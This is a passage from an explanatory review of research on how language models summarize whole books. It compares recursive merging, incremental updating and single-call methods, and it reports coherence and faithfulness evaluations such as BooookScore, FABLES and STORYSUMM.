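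Wu and colleagues' main criticism of their model's summaries was that they lacked coherence and often read like a list of events. The model had difficulty condensing a long chain of events into one, or describing a character's state of mind. The abstraction ratings don't clearly support this criticism, at least in the published samples. The best human-written summary of *Big Summer* received 4.0 for abstraction and the model's summary 5.0, although the human one scored 7.0 overall. These samples are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to overturn the general criticism, but they suggest that readers will forgive a plain account of events if it is complete and easy to follow.

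### Why training on the whole tree did not help

The best model trained on the full tree did about as well on whole books as the one trained only on the first subtree, although Wu and colleagues had expected further training on the upper levels of the tree to make the final summaries more coherent. A later version with still more full-tree training was noticeably worse. The researchers had already seen this decline in the ratings of individual steps, so they used the earlier full-tree model for their other results.

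Low-quality training data may have been one cause. The model wrote the summaries used in merging tasks, and when these were less coherent, labellers agreed less often about which merged summary was better. Training on higher levels too early therefore gave the reward model less reliable comparisons.

Another possible explanation was the mix of training tasks. In an average tree, about nine out of ten calls summarize passages of the book, but only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning did. The best full-tree model improved at the higher levels and got worse at the lower ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The task mix cannot fully explain the results of the later model, which did worse at every level. Wu and colleagues also did little tuning of the largest models because of the cost, and they could not rule out a bug or bad luck in one training run.

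These uncertainties limit what we can learn from the failure about recursive summarization. Training a model to merge its own summaries may be difficult, or OpenAI may have had a bad training run. The success of the first-subtree model is easier to interpret. It had practised only one round of merging, on the openings of books, yet it could apply the skill to complete books.

### Scores on BookSum and NarrativeQA

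Wu and colleagues also compared their models with the systems that Kryściński and colleagues had tested on BookSum. The figures for those systems come from an early version of the BookSum paper and differ slightly from the later figures. The "oracle" in the table uses the study guide's summary to choose which sentences to copy from the book, so its scores indicate roughly how well copying could do.

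| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that copies sentences | 46.62 | 9.17 | 18.31 | 0.082 |
| BertExt, which copies sentences | 36.71 | 6.16 | 13.40 | 0.028 |
| T5, trained on BookSum | 39.46 | 7.69 | 13.77 | 0.060 |
| OpenAI 6B, full tree | 36.79 | 7.22 | 14.84 | 0.125 |
| OpenAI 175B, full tree | 41.51 | 10.46 | 16.88 | 0.182 |
| OpenAI 175B, first subtree | 43.19 | 10.63 | 17.10 | 0.178 |

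The larger OpenAI models beat BertExt and T5 on every measure, and also beat the oracle on ROUGE-2 and BERTScore. They outscored T5 by about three or four ROUGE points, but T5 was a weak baseline because its paragraph summaries were never merged.

The scores also measure intermediate summaries rather than OpenAI's final ones. The final summaries were much shorter than the study guides' summaries, so Wu and colleagues joined the summaries from the level just below and submitted those instead. The scores therefore leave out the last merge, where errors from every level come together. Even the joined summaries averaged only 719 tokens for the full-tree model and 806 for the first-subtree model, and this difference may contribute to the first-subtree model's higher ROUGE-1 score. When Wu and colleagues adjusted BERTScore for length, both models scored 0.174.

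GPT-3's training data may also have included the BookSum books or their study guides. Wu and colleagues could not rule this out, but after inspecting the trees they believed the summaries mostly followed the structure of the books and did not come from memory.

*Long Document Summarization with Top-down and Bottom-up Inference* (2022) describes a much smaller model that roughly matched these scores. It had 464 million parameters, about 1/380 as many as the large GPT-3. It summarized each chapter in one pass, then summarized the joined chapter summaries. On whole books it scored 44.19 on ROUGE-1, 10.89 on ROUGE-2 and 16.13 on ROUGE-L, slightly above OpenAI's best model on the first two and below it on the third.

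The 2022 paper suggests that one split into chapters leaves fewer opportunities for errors to accumulate than several rounds of merging. Its model also had a different design, which related nearby words to one another, built a representation of each longer segment, and used these to adjust its representation of every word. The training data may matter more than either difference. This model learned from BookSum's own study-guide summaries, while OpenAI's labellers wrote theirs under different instructions, and ROUGE scores are higher for wording that resembles the study guides. The paper therefore shows that a small model with one split can get a similar ROUGE score, but not that readers would have found its summaries equally good.

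NarrativeQA tests whether a system can answer questions about books and film scripts. Wu and colleagues gave their model's summaries, instead of the original texts, to a separate question-answering model called UnifiedQA. Its best score was 21.55 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the answers match the expected ones. The best earlier system, which searched the full text for relevant passages, scored 32.0. The results were closer on METEOR, a more flexible measure of matching words, with 10.58 for UnifiedQA and 11.1 for the earlier system. OpenAI first announced a record on this test, then withdrew the claim after learning of the earlier system.

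On the NarrativeQA test, the full-tree model's answers scored 21.03 on ROUGE-L with the joined summaries that went into the last merge, and 18.47 with the final summary alone. Some loss is inevitable when a text becomes so much shorter, but the comparison confirms that the last merge removed information readers might want.

Wu and colleagues also tried using GPT-3 to answer the questions. It did extremely well without any summary, which suggests that it had memorized the books, so it would have been useless for testing the summaries.

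In a small additional experiment, Wu and colleagues repeated the whole tree procedure with a question included at every step, telling the model to answer it or to keep relevant information. They checked 100 questions themselves and found that 29 final outputs contained a correct answer and 8 more contained a partial answer. Ordinary summaries of the same kind gave 10 correct and 12 partial answers. Only the instructions differed, so the model could have kept many of the missing details if it had been told they were relevant. Asking about the lamp oil at the start would similarly make a model more likely to keep that detail, but a person who wants a summary of an unfamiliar novel does not know to ask about it.

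### No comparison with a single call

Wu and colleagues did not test summarizing a whole book in one step. This would have required a model with a context window longer than GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, and training it would have required many complete books paired with summaries. Study guides covered only hundreds of well-known titles. Labellers could have written more summaries, but because they would have had to read each book, they would have produced far fewer examples in the same time than by summarizing short passages. Wu and colleagues also expected one-step training to be much harder, so they concluded that the approach was probably infeasible "with naive methods" and left it to later research. They also did not try training a long-context model to imitate the finished recursive system, which would not have required new human summaries.

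Other researchers could not run the missing comparison between recursion and a single call on the same model. OpenAI published samples of the summaries, but a spokesperson told the news site VentureBeat that it had no plans to release the model, according to a quotation in the forum thread *OpenAI's Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Anyone making the comparison would have to use other models, usually without special training for either method.

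Saxena, Tang and Keller (2025) later removed one of the technical obstacles. In *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching*, they trained a version of BART on complete documents of more than 500,000 tokens. Training normally keeps a model's intermediate calculations for the entire text in memory, which is impractical at that length. Their method processes the text in separate windows and repeats each window's calculations when it needs them to adjust the model. The part of the model that writes the summary can draw on all the windows, so it doesn't rely on intermediate summaries that may have left out something important. They reported better results than earlier methods without adding any parameters. However, they used a far smaller model than GPT-3 and did not repeat OpenAI's training on human comparisons.

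## Coherence: what readers found confusing in the summaries

The readers who rated OpenAI's summaries knew the books, so they could fill in a missing name or motive from memory, which most people who want a summary cannot do. Chang and colleagues instead gave annotators only the summary and asked them to mark whatever confused them. The study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, but its main models were the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude 2 as it was in September 2023. It compares hierarchical merging with incremental updating. It does not test summarizing a book in a single call, although one experiment with very large chunks comes close.

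### Reading the summary without the book

Chang and colleagues avoided BookSum because GPT-4 could complete several of its reference summaries from their opening words. Instead they bought 100 books published within the previous year. They found reviews of these books online but no summaries. The collection mixes fiction, memoir and other nonfiction, and some of the novels shift between narrators or periods. The average book has 190,000 tokens, more than 1.5 times the length of *The Customs Shed*.

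GPT-4 summarized each book twice, once by merging and once by updating. The chunks were 4,096 tokens long, so an average book had about 47 of them, and the running summary was limited to 1,200 tokens. Four annotators with long proofreading experience took 25 books each. They highlighted every confusing passage and wrote a question about what was unclear. In one summary, "a mysterious man" introduces the hero, Proctor, to Arrivalism, and the annotator asked who the man was.

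The annotators marked 353 errors in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones, about 2.4 times as many. Part of that gap is due to length. The published rates add up to 12.7 errors per 100 sentences for merging and 21.9 for updating, which implies that the updated summaries had over a third more sentences. Per sentence, updating produced about 1.7 times as many errors.

### Eight kinds of confusion

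Chang and colleagues sorted the marked passages into eight types. The table gives the number of errors per 100 sentences.

| Type | Fault in the summary | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | Mentions a person, place or thing without enough explanation | 3.71 | 7.30 |
| Event omission | Mentions an event without key details | 2.27 | 4.25 |
| Causal omission | Leaves a reason or motive unexplained | 1.21 | 2.75 |
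| Discontinuity | Jumps suddenly in time or point of view | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Duplication | Repeats the same information | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Salience | Includes a detail with no bearing on the main plot | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Inconsistency | Contradicts itself | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Language | Has a grammar or spelling mistake, or ambiguous wording | 0.71 | 0.82 |

More than half of the errors under either method were omissions of an entity, an event or a cause. A reader can notice these omissions only when the summary mentions something without explaining it. For example, an annotator who reads that Ines forgives Aldous for the letter will ask who Aldous is, but wouldn't notice the omission if the summary left out both Aldous and the letter.

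Chang and colleagues had suspected that updating would produce more coherent summaries than merging, because a model that reads the chunks in order should have the context of what came before. They attribute merging's advantage to the instructions. A merging model only has to summarize or combine, while an updating model has to decide what to add from the new chunk, what to drop from the running summary and whether to reorganize it.

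Updating also needs repeated compression, because Chang and colleagues found that the model kept adding to the running summary and seldom removed anything. Each compression can cut the sentence that introduced Aldous while keeping a later sentence that depends on it. The study did not trace individual errors to individual compressions, but the high rate of entity omissions is what one would expect if such cuts were common.

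Merging did better than updating on every type of error except inconsistency, where the two methods were practically equal. The rates correspond to roughly 29 inconsistencies in all the merged summaries and 37 in the updated ones, which are longer. Merging may have no advantage on inconsistency because the model writes the chunk summaries separately and can describe the same person in incompatible ways, as OpenAI's model did when it turned one dead brother into two men.

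An annotator without the book also can't tell what caused an inconsistency. One summary had Proctor marrying his brother Malcolm to Cynthia, and the annotator asked how that was possible if Cynthia was their mother. The model might have confused the characters, or the summary might have left out the novel's explanation. Salience is also hard to judge without the book. A reader who learns that Lorne borrowed a can of lamp oil will think the detail pointless unless the summary connects it to the fire.

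### BooookScore

Human annotation was slow and expensive, so Chang and colleagues built an automatic judge to do the same work. GPT-4 receives the eight definitions, two example summaries with 42 annotated sentences, the full summary under test and one sentence from it. It either replies "No confusion" or writes a question and names the type of error. The program repeats this for every sentence. (When the researchers had GPT-4 annotate a whole summary at once, it asked too many trivial questions.) The score is the share of sentences that pass:

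BooookScore(S) = (1/*n*) × Σ [judge(E, S, sᵢ) = "No confusion"]

Here *S* is the summary, *n* is its number of sentences, *E* is the prompt with its definitions and examples, and sᵢ is the sentence being tested. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose a summary of *The Customs Shed* has twenty sentences and the judge objects to three: the one about Aldous, a sudden jump to the prison, and a second account of the arrest. The score is 17/20, or 85 on the study's scale of 0 to 100. The sentence about Aldous counts once even if it prompts two questions, one about the man and one about the letter. It also counts as much as a clumsy phrase would, because the score gives no extra weight to serious errors. If the model adds the clear but false sentence "Tomas burns down the warehouse to protect his sister", the score rises to 18/21, or about 86.

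To validate GPT-4 as a judge, Chang and colleagues mixed its objections with those of the four human annotators and asked the annotators to assess them without telling them which were which. No annotator assessed a book they had annotated earlier. They accepted 78.2 percent of GPT-4's objections and 79.7 percent of the human ones, including cases where the passage was confusing but the question was poor.

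These figures measure precision, the share of objections that are justified, but not recall, the share of all confusing passages that the judge finds. A judge that missed half of the confusing passages could have the same precision as one that found them all. Measuring recall would have required several people to annotate every summary, which the researchers considered too expensive.

The overall scores calculated from human annotations were close to those calculated from GPT-4's, at 89.4 against 90.8 for merging and 82.1 against 82.4 for updating. The annotations differed more on the types of error. GPT-4 labelled too many sentences as omissions and marked duplication and bad wording less often than people did. BooookScore is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to diagnosing their faults.

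BLANC and SUPERT, two older automatic measures that also need no reference summary, were much less useful. They gave nearly the same score to every model, and both ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above the version of Claude 2 whose summaries Chang and colleagues read and judged clearly better.

The UMass Amherst NLP research group says a major limitation of its study is that it assessed only coherence. In the group's next project, people who knew the books checked whether the summaries were accurate.

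### From small chunks to very large ones

Chang and colleagues then used BooookScore to compare five models. They reduced the chunks to 2,048 tokens and the summary limit to 900 so that they could include models with small context windows. They also ran Claude 2 with chunks of 88,000 tokens.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
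| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2,048 | 72.4 | – |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

With small chunks, every model that could do both tasks produced more coherent summaries by merging than by updating, and updating reduced coherence most in the weaker models. LLaMA 2 could not update at all. It copied text from the chunks until it reached the limit, then failed to compress the summary when instructed. These scores may miss some faults caused by chunking, because phrases such as "in the current segment" often remained in the final summaries and the researchers used an extra prompt to clean them up.

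The two rows for Claude 2 are the study's closest test of a long context. An average book makes 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens but only three of 88,000, so the model revises its running summary twice instead of 92 times. With the larger chunks, the share of confusing sentences in these summaries fell from 21.4 percent to 9.1 percent. Merging did not benefit, and its score dropped by 0.8.

That small decline and updating's 0.6-point lead with large chunks are probably not meaningful. When Chang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the scores of 100 GPT-4 summaries, the average had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The improvement in updating is eight times that standard deviation.

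The test suggests that repeated revision made the updated summaries confusing, since updating and merging produced equally coherent summaries when little revision was needed. But even the largest chunks held less than half of an average book, so the test doesn't show how coherent Claude 2's summaries would have been if it had read a whole book in a single call. It also gives no reason to expect that a single call would have scored higher than merging, which already scored above 90 with chunks of about five pages.

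A summary could also score high on coherence while omitting a major part of the story, because readers can't be confused about characters they have never heard of. Chang and colleagues read the summaries of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo padded theirs with vague, repetitive sentences about resilience and identity. Claude 2 with large chunks seldom did this, but it left out the entire story of the first generation and concentrated on the end of the book.

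The study's only true single-call comparison used short stories. GPT-4 summarized science fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words in one call, with the end cut off if a story did not fit, and by updating with chunks of 256 or 512 tokens. The single call scored 14.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, and updating scored 13.2 and 13.7, a small difference. In a close reading of the summaries of one story, *Venus Is a Man's World*, the researchers found the single-call version more coherent than both the updated version and a human-written one. The updated version covered similar events but was more disjointed. However, chunks of a page or less are an extreme case, and the study reports no BooookScore for these stories.

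### Coherence and preference

Readers don't necessarily prefer the more coherent summary. Chang and colleagues showed the same four annotators 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries. Each pair had one merged and one updated summary, in random order and without method labels.

| Question | Merging preferred | Updating preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 11 | 83 | 6 |
| Structure and pacing | 59 | 35 | 6 |
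| Logic and clarity | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| Overall | 54 | 44 | 2 |

Annotators preferred merging for structure and logic, as the error counts would predict. They overwhelmingly preferred updating for detail, and some thought the extra detail was worth the confusion. The overall split of 54 to 44 could be due to chance, since annotators choosing at random would produce one at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

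The preference for detail also needs some caution, since readers may like a detail that is false or unimportant. But it does show that a reader who chooses a method only by its BooookScore gives up some detail. GPT-4's updated summaries had more confusing sentences partly because they covered more of the story. Chang and colleagues found no visible relation between the length of these summaries and their scores, however, so length alone does not explain the scores.

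### Coherence in a single call

In *PRISM*, Jayalath, Wendt and colleagues (2024) applied BooookScore to summaries that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote with the whole book in its context window. They used 50 books of more than 100,000 tokens each. For the chunked methods, they used the same model with its window limited to 32,000 tokens, so differences in scores between methods don't come from a change of model. They report scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

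| Method | BooookScore |
|---|---|
| Single call | 0.67 |
| PRISM, best version | 0.65 |
| Incremental updating | 0.63 |
| Hierarchical merging | 0.51 |

A 25-sentence summary would have about 17 clear sentences if written in a single call, 16 if written by updating, and 13 if written by merging. The standard errors over repeated runs were 0.01 or less, so randomness in the model's writing is unlikely to explain this ranking.

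This is the best evidence that a single call can improve coherence, but the results are hard to reconcile with those of the earlier study. All the scores are far below those of GPT-4 and Claude 2 in that study, even though Gemini 1.5 Pro is a newer model, so they can be compared only with one another. Updating also scored higher than merging here, the reverse of the earlier result. One possible reason is that Jayalath and colleagues describe merging summaries two at a time, while Chang and colleagues merged as many as would fit. A book in 32 chunks needs five rounds of merging if the model merges two summaries at a time, but only two rounds if it merges ten. The single call's large lead over merging may therefore reflect a weak form of merging, and its lead over updating is only one sentence in 25.

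PRISM, the study's new method, is a form of incremental updating that reduces rewriting. The model keeps a set of labelled entries instead of a running prose summary. For each new chunk, it proposes additions or changes to particular entries, and a program applies them. For *The Customs Shed*, the entry on Lorne could stay intact while the model revised the entry on Tomas, whereas a prose summary might lose Lorne's introduction in the next compression. With chunks of only 2,000 tokens, the best version scored within 0.02 of the single call. But the other hand-designed versions scored 0.63, no better than ordinary updating, and a version whose entry format a model had designed scored 0.61.

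Human ratings suggest a trade-off between two aspects of coherence, flow and readability. In *NexusSum*, experts compared summaries of Korean television dramas. They rated the chunked summaries higher than the single-call ones for flow (3.34 vs. 2.83) but much lower for readability (2.17 vs. 4.17). The chunked system turns dialogue into prose, summarizes groups of scenes, joins the results and compresses them piece by piece. It then joins the compressed pieces without a final merge to smooth the transitions, which may be why the text was hard to read. Drama scripts rely on dialogue much more than most novels do, so this result may not apply to books.

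Newer models can outscore people on coherence. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to rate summaries by humans and five models on scales from 1 to 5. The summaries covered Chinese novels, science articles, news, recorded talks and European Union law. Averaged over the five collections, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than humans on coherence. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, and usually won the overall ranking.

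The study has no chunked summaries for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models did better because they read the whole text at once. The models used simpler sentences, repeated the same words more often, and kept closer to the order of the original than the human writers did, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this explains the models' advantage. All three make a summary easier to follow, and a model can do them whether it reads a novel in one call or in thirty chunks.

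## Faithfulness and omissions: what people who had read the books found wrong

The annotators who marked confusing passages could not tell whether the clear passages were true, because they had not read the books. Paying people to read a novel just to check a few summaries is expensive, so for *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read the books for pleasure. All five models they tested have since been superseded, but the study is still the most detailed human check of what models get wrong when they summarize novels.

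### Checking summaries claim by claim

Kim and colleagues recruited 14 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing website, and bought 26 books that the recruits had read. Most are romances, fantasies or thrillers, and the average length is 121,000 tokens, almost the same as *The Customs Shed*. The researchers wanted books from 2023 and 2024 so that the models would not have seen them in training, but the list includes one novel from 2020 and one from 2022.

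In February 2024, each model summarized every book in about 600 tokens, which gave 130 summaries. GPT-4 then divided the summaries into 3,158 claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim could be checked separately. The annotators labelled every claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They could search the text of the book, and they gave reasons and quotations where possible, along with a general comment on each summary. Annotators were paid $200 per book to check its five summaries, which took about 11 hours, and the annotation cost $5,200 in total.

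One of the books is Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals*, in which Iris Winnow and Roman Kitt compete for a job at a newspaper. In the summary by Mixtral, an open model, a long sentence about Roman's talent and background ends by saying that his father is pressing him to join the family business. GPT-4 extracted this as a separate claim. The annotator rejected it, explaining that Roman's father bribes people so that his son can have his dream job. Kim and colleagues classified it as a false claim about a character's state. Someone who hadn't read the book would have no reason to doubt the claim, since rich fathers in novels often want their sons in the family firm.

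Annotators could not always judge a claim from the book alone. In the example Kim and colleagues published with their data, Claude 3 Opus's summary describes Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* as the first book in its series. The annotator marked this as false because *Wildfire* is the second, but noted that this information is not in the novel.

### Faithfulness by model and chunk size

The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that received each label.

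| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

Claude's figures leave out two books for which it failed to produce a summary. For one of them, Emma Cline's *The Guest*, it had correctly summarized most of the book as a story about a young woman in the Hamptons, but the other summary it had to merge described the text only as a table of contents or metadata. Claude replied that the two did not seem to belong to the same story. Including the claims from both failed outputs lowers its share of faithful claims to 88.9 percent.

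Kim and colleagues used hierarchical merging for all five models, so none of the 130 summaries is documented as coming from a single call. Only one of the 26 books is longer than Claude's chunk size, so Claude probably received most books whole. But the two failed merges involved books of 90,000 tokens or fewer, which should have fitted easily into one chunk, and Kim and colleagues do not report how many other books the program divided. GPT-4 Turbo must have received most of the books in two or three pieces, since 21 of them exceed 100,000 tokens.

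Each model ran at only one chunk size, so the ranking cannot show whether larger chunks make summaries more faithful. Claude's lead could come from a better model, a larger chunk or both. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims, although Turbo's chunks were nearly fifty times as large. Large chunks evidently did not guarantee a more faithful summary, but they may have made up for some other weakness in GPT-4 Turbo. The three models that used chunks of 2,048 tokens can be compared more fairly, and their shares of faithful claims differ by almost ten percentage points.

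Few summaries are fully faithful, even when a high share of their claims are. Claude's summaries had about 23 claims each, and on average two were not fully faithful. If each claim independently had a 0.91 probability of being faithful, only about 11 percent of summaries would be fully faithful. The annotators found even fewer, four out of 130 according to one part of the study and five according to another. None of the four that the study attributes to a model came from Claude. In the worst summaries, up to two-thirds of the claims were wrong or partly wrong.

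### Why false claims are hard to refute

Kim and colleagues analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims, leaving out 42 that the annotators had not explained clearly enough. Some claims belonged to more than one type.

| Type of false claim | Share (%) | Example from a summary | The annotator's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character or relationship | 38.6 | Roman's father presses him to join the family business | He bribes people to get Roman his dream job |
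| Event | 31.5 | Patricia confronts June over her dead daughter's manuscript | She never confronts June |
| Cause or effect | 11.2 | Alan is a suspect because the murders were so meticulous | He is a suspect because he abused Lilly |
| Description of the whole book | 11.2 | The story is told out of order, with flashbacks | It is mostly told in order |
| Thought or feeling | 7.5 | Juniper feels admiration for Athena | Nothing in the book shows this |

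Some of these claims are easy to refute. One summary says that a character called Maggie had a brief affair with a doctor, but the book states that they were married. Only 36.8 percent of the false claims could be refuted this directly. For another 50.2 percent, the annotator had to reason indirectly, by combining several pieces of evidence or arguing that the book never supports the claim. Refuting the rest depended on a subjective judgment or on information from outside the book.

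The claim about Patricia, for example, is hard to check because a novel does not normally contain a sentence saying that a confrontation never took place. The annotator has to know what happens whenever the two characters meet. If a summary of *The Customs Shed* wrongly said that Ines visits her brother in prison, no single page would prove it wrong. An annotator could check the prison chapters, but Ines might also mention a visit much later.

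Annotators had the same problem with true claims about themes. One wrote that they could tell immediately whether such a claim was right but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. The quotations annotators did supply often referred to people only as "he" or "she", so someone who had not read the book could not have used them to judge the claim. This is one reason the automatic judges tested on the same claims also missed many of the false ones.

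### What the summaries left out

A list of claims can be entirely true and still omit the main event of the book. Kim and colleagues therefore sorted the annotators' general comments by the kinds of omission they mentioned. The table gives the percentage of each model's summaries that received each complaint.

| Omission | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
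| Any important omission | 52 | 81 | 65 | 85 | 65 |
| Events | 33 | 58 | 38 | 65 | 38 |
| Details of events, people or things | 17 | 38 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| Characters | 4 | 23 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| Themes | 13 | 15 | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Relationships | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 |

Annotators complained most often about missing events for every model, though for Mixtral they complained just as often about missing details. One summary of *The Guest* left out a scene near the beginning where the heroine almost drowns. A summary of *She Is a Haunting*, a horror novel set in a colonial house, left out the main antagonists. Another annotator complained that the claims never mentioned water, pools and beaches, which recur as metaphors throughout the book.

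A missing detail can matter as much as a missing event. In *Divine Rivals*, Iris exchanges letters with a stranger called Carver, who turns out to be Roman. GPT-4 Turbo's summary mentions the letters and describes Roman at length, but omits that he is Carver. A coherence test would not detect this omission.

These comments don't clearly support the structural argument that small chunks lose themes. Annotators complained about a missing theme in only one of GPT-4's 26 summaries, compared with four of GPT-4 Turbo's and three of Claude's 24. They also made fewer complaints about missing events for GPT-4 than for GPT-4 Turbo, as one would expect if small chunks force a model to write something about every part of the book. But the models differ in other ways, and the counts are small. The annotators also didn't list every omission, so a summary without a complaint may still have left out something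 important.

The models with large chunks had their clearest advantage in the order of events. Annotators found chronological errors in 33 percent of Claude's summaries and 36 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's, compared with 46 to 62 percent for the three models with small chunks. Having most of the book in the context window may make it easier for a model to put events in the right order.

### Endings, acknowledgements and invented characters

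Claude and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes gave too much space to the end of a book at the expense of the beginning. This happened in at least 20 percent of Claude's summaries and 7.7 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's. Claude's summary of *Wildfire*, for example, spent too long on the epilogue. Readers complained of overemphasis of any kind in only 21 percent of Claude's summaries, so nearly all of those complaints must have concerned endings. OpenAI's 2021 model instead tended to concentrate on the earlier parts of books.

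Kim and colleagues suspected a weakness in how models process long inputs. Other researchers have tested for this weakness by moving material to different positions in the input. Chunking could also contribute to the overemphasis on endings. If GPT-4 Turbo summarized *The Customs Shed* in chunks of up to 100,000 tokens, the last 20,000 tokens would form a second chunk. If both chunk summaries were about the same length, the last sixth of the novel would account for half of the material to be merged.

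The end of the file also caused a different problem, because the researchers had kept everything in the electronic books, including tables of contents, acknowledgements and authors' biographies. The last chunk of some books contained only such material, and the models had to summarize it as though it were part of the story. In one fantasy novel, the author's social media accounts appear briefly at the end. GPT-4 Turbo's summary added four characters who are not in the book, including an Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator, and described the novel as exploring fame in the digital age. The annotator pointed out that the story is not set in the modern world.

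Such material affected 19 to 35 percent of the summaries by the other four models and none of Claude's, though Claude's figure excludes the two failed merges, which had the same cause. These errors are an extreme case of reading pages out of context, since a model that had the novel and the author's biography in the same call could more easily tell them apart. Removing the extra pages beforehand would also have prevented the errors, so they do not prove that recursive summarization has to be this unfaithful.

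### Errors that careful readers miss

In Kim and colleagues' study, most books had only one annotator. Two books had a second, and the two annotators agreed on 91 percent of 115 claims. This suggests the labels are reliable, though both annotators may have missed some of the same errors.

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens in *STORYSUMM*. They used 32 amateur stories from Reddit, averaging 767 words, so annotators could read each in full. GPT and Claude models produced three summaries of each story, 96 in all.

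Faithfulness ratings varied widely with the choice of annotators. When four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged each summary as a whole, they rated 97 percent of the summaries as faithful. Workers from Upwork rated 64 percent as faithful, and the researchers rated 45 percent as faithful.

In the main test, three Upwork workers judged every sentence of the summaries and explained their objections. Their agreement was almost perfect, at 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two workers rejected the same sentence, and by this standard 63.5 percent of the summaries were faithful.

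Subbiah and colleagues then checked the same summaries in two other ways. In the first, three of the researchers judged each summary and discussed their disagreements until they reached a decision. Before discussion, all three agreed on only 46 percent of the summaries. In the second, GPT-4 suggested possible errors and three new Upwork workers decided whether each was real. This method found the most errors, but the workers also accepted some false suggestions, so the researchers reviewed the results and removed those.

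When they combined all three methods, the share of faithful summaries fell to 37.5 percent, with 60 of the 96 containing an error. The original annotators had found only 35 of those 60.

The missed errors were real but easy to overlook. In one story, a woman approaches a man who tells her that he has a husband, and the husband then insults her by calling her "Karen". The summary attributes the insult to the man who turned her down. Only the workers with GPT-4's suggestions found this mistake. Two of the three methods also missed an error in a summary which says that the narrator, Jane, forces Margot to throw tracking devices out of a window. In the story, Jane throws them herself.

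These results suggest that the annotators of *FABLES* also missed errors, perhaps more of them, since their books were over a hundred times as long. The size of the effect can't be applied to *FABLES* directly, because Subbiah and colleagues counted summaries with any error, while Kim and colleagues counted individual claims. Missed errors could also affect the ranking of models. Of GPT-4's nine unfaithful summaries in the sentence-by-sentence test, seven had errors that one of the three annotators missed, compared with one of ChatGPT's five. If better models make subtler mistakes, a single annotator will miss more of them, and the best model's lead will look larger than it is.

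### Later counts

The way a summary is divided into claims also changes the result. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) reused 22 of the 26 books and the original summaries of their chunks, but had the models merge these summaries again. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced half of the new summaries and GPT-4 the other half, with the same chunk size of 2,048 tokens. Of 734 claims, 14 percent were not fully supported by the book. The rate was 12 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14 percent for GPT-4. In the original study, 28 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims and 22 percent of GPT-4's were not labeled "faithful".

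The models had hardly changed, so much of the difference probably comes from the measurement. Metropolitansky and Larson used a different program to extract the claims and labelled many of them by matching them to statements that the first annotators had accepted. Smaller claims can also lower the error rate. Suppose a summary says that Lorne, the harbourmaster, confesses to Ines in the church, but in the book he confesses in the shed. If this counts as one claim, it is only partly supported, so the error rate is 100 percent. If it is split into three claims about his job, his confession and the place, only the place is wrong, and the error rate is 33 percent.

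No one appears to have made a comparable human count of false claims in book summaries by the models of 2025 and 2026. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports frequent unsupported statements from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude models on book-length texts, but an automated procedure produced its labels. Liu and colleagues had crowd workers rate newer models for faithfulness, but the scores are averages across several kinds of text, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of false claims about novels.

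## Direct comparisons of chunked and whole-book summarization

Kim and colleagues could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. Doing so requires having one model summarize the same books both ways. Several research groups did this with models released in 2024, and their results conflict. Chunked methods usually matched a reference summary more closely, but summarizing the whole book in a single call gave more coherent summaries in one study and more accurate character profiles in another.

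### Merging with passages from the book

Ou and Lapata tested the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on 194 books published after 2022. The books average 133,246 tokens, and experts had written a plot summary of each for SuperSummary, a subscription study-guide website. Each model summarized every book in a single call, by plain hierarchical merging, and by hierarchical merging that also used passages from the book.

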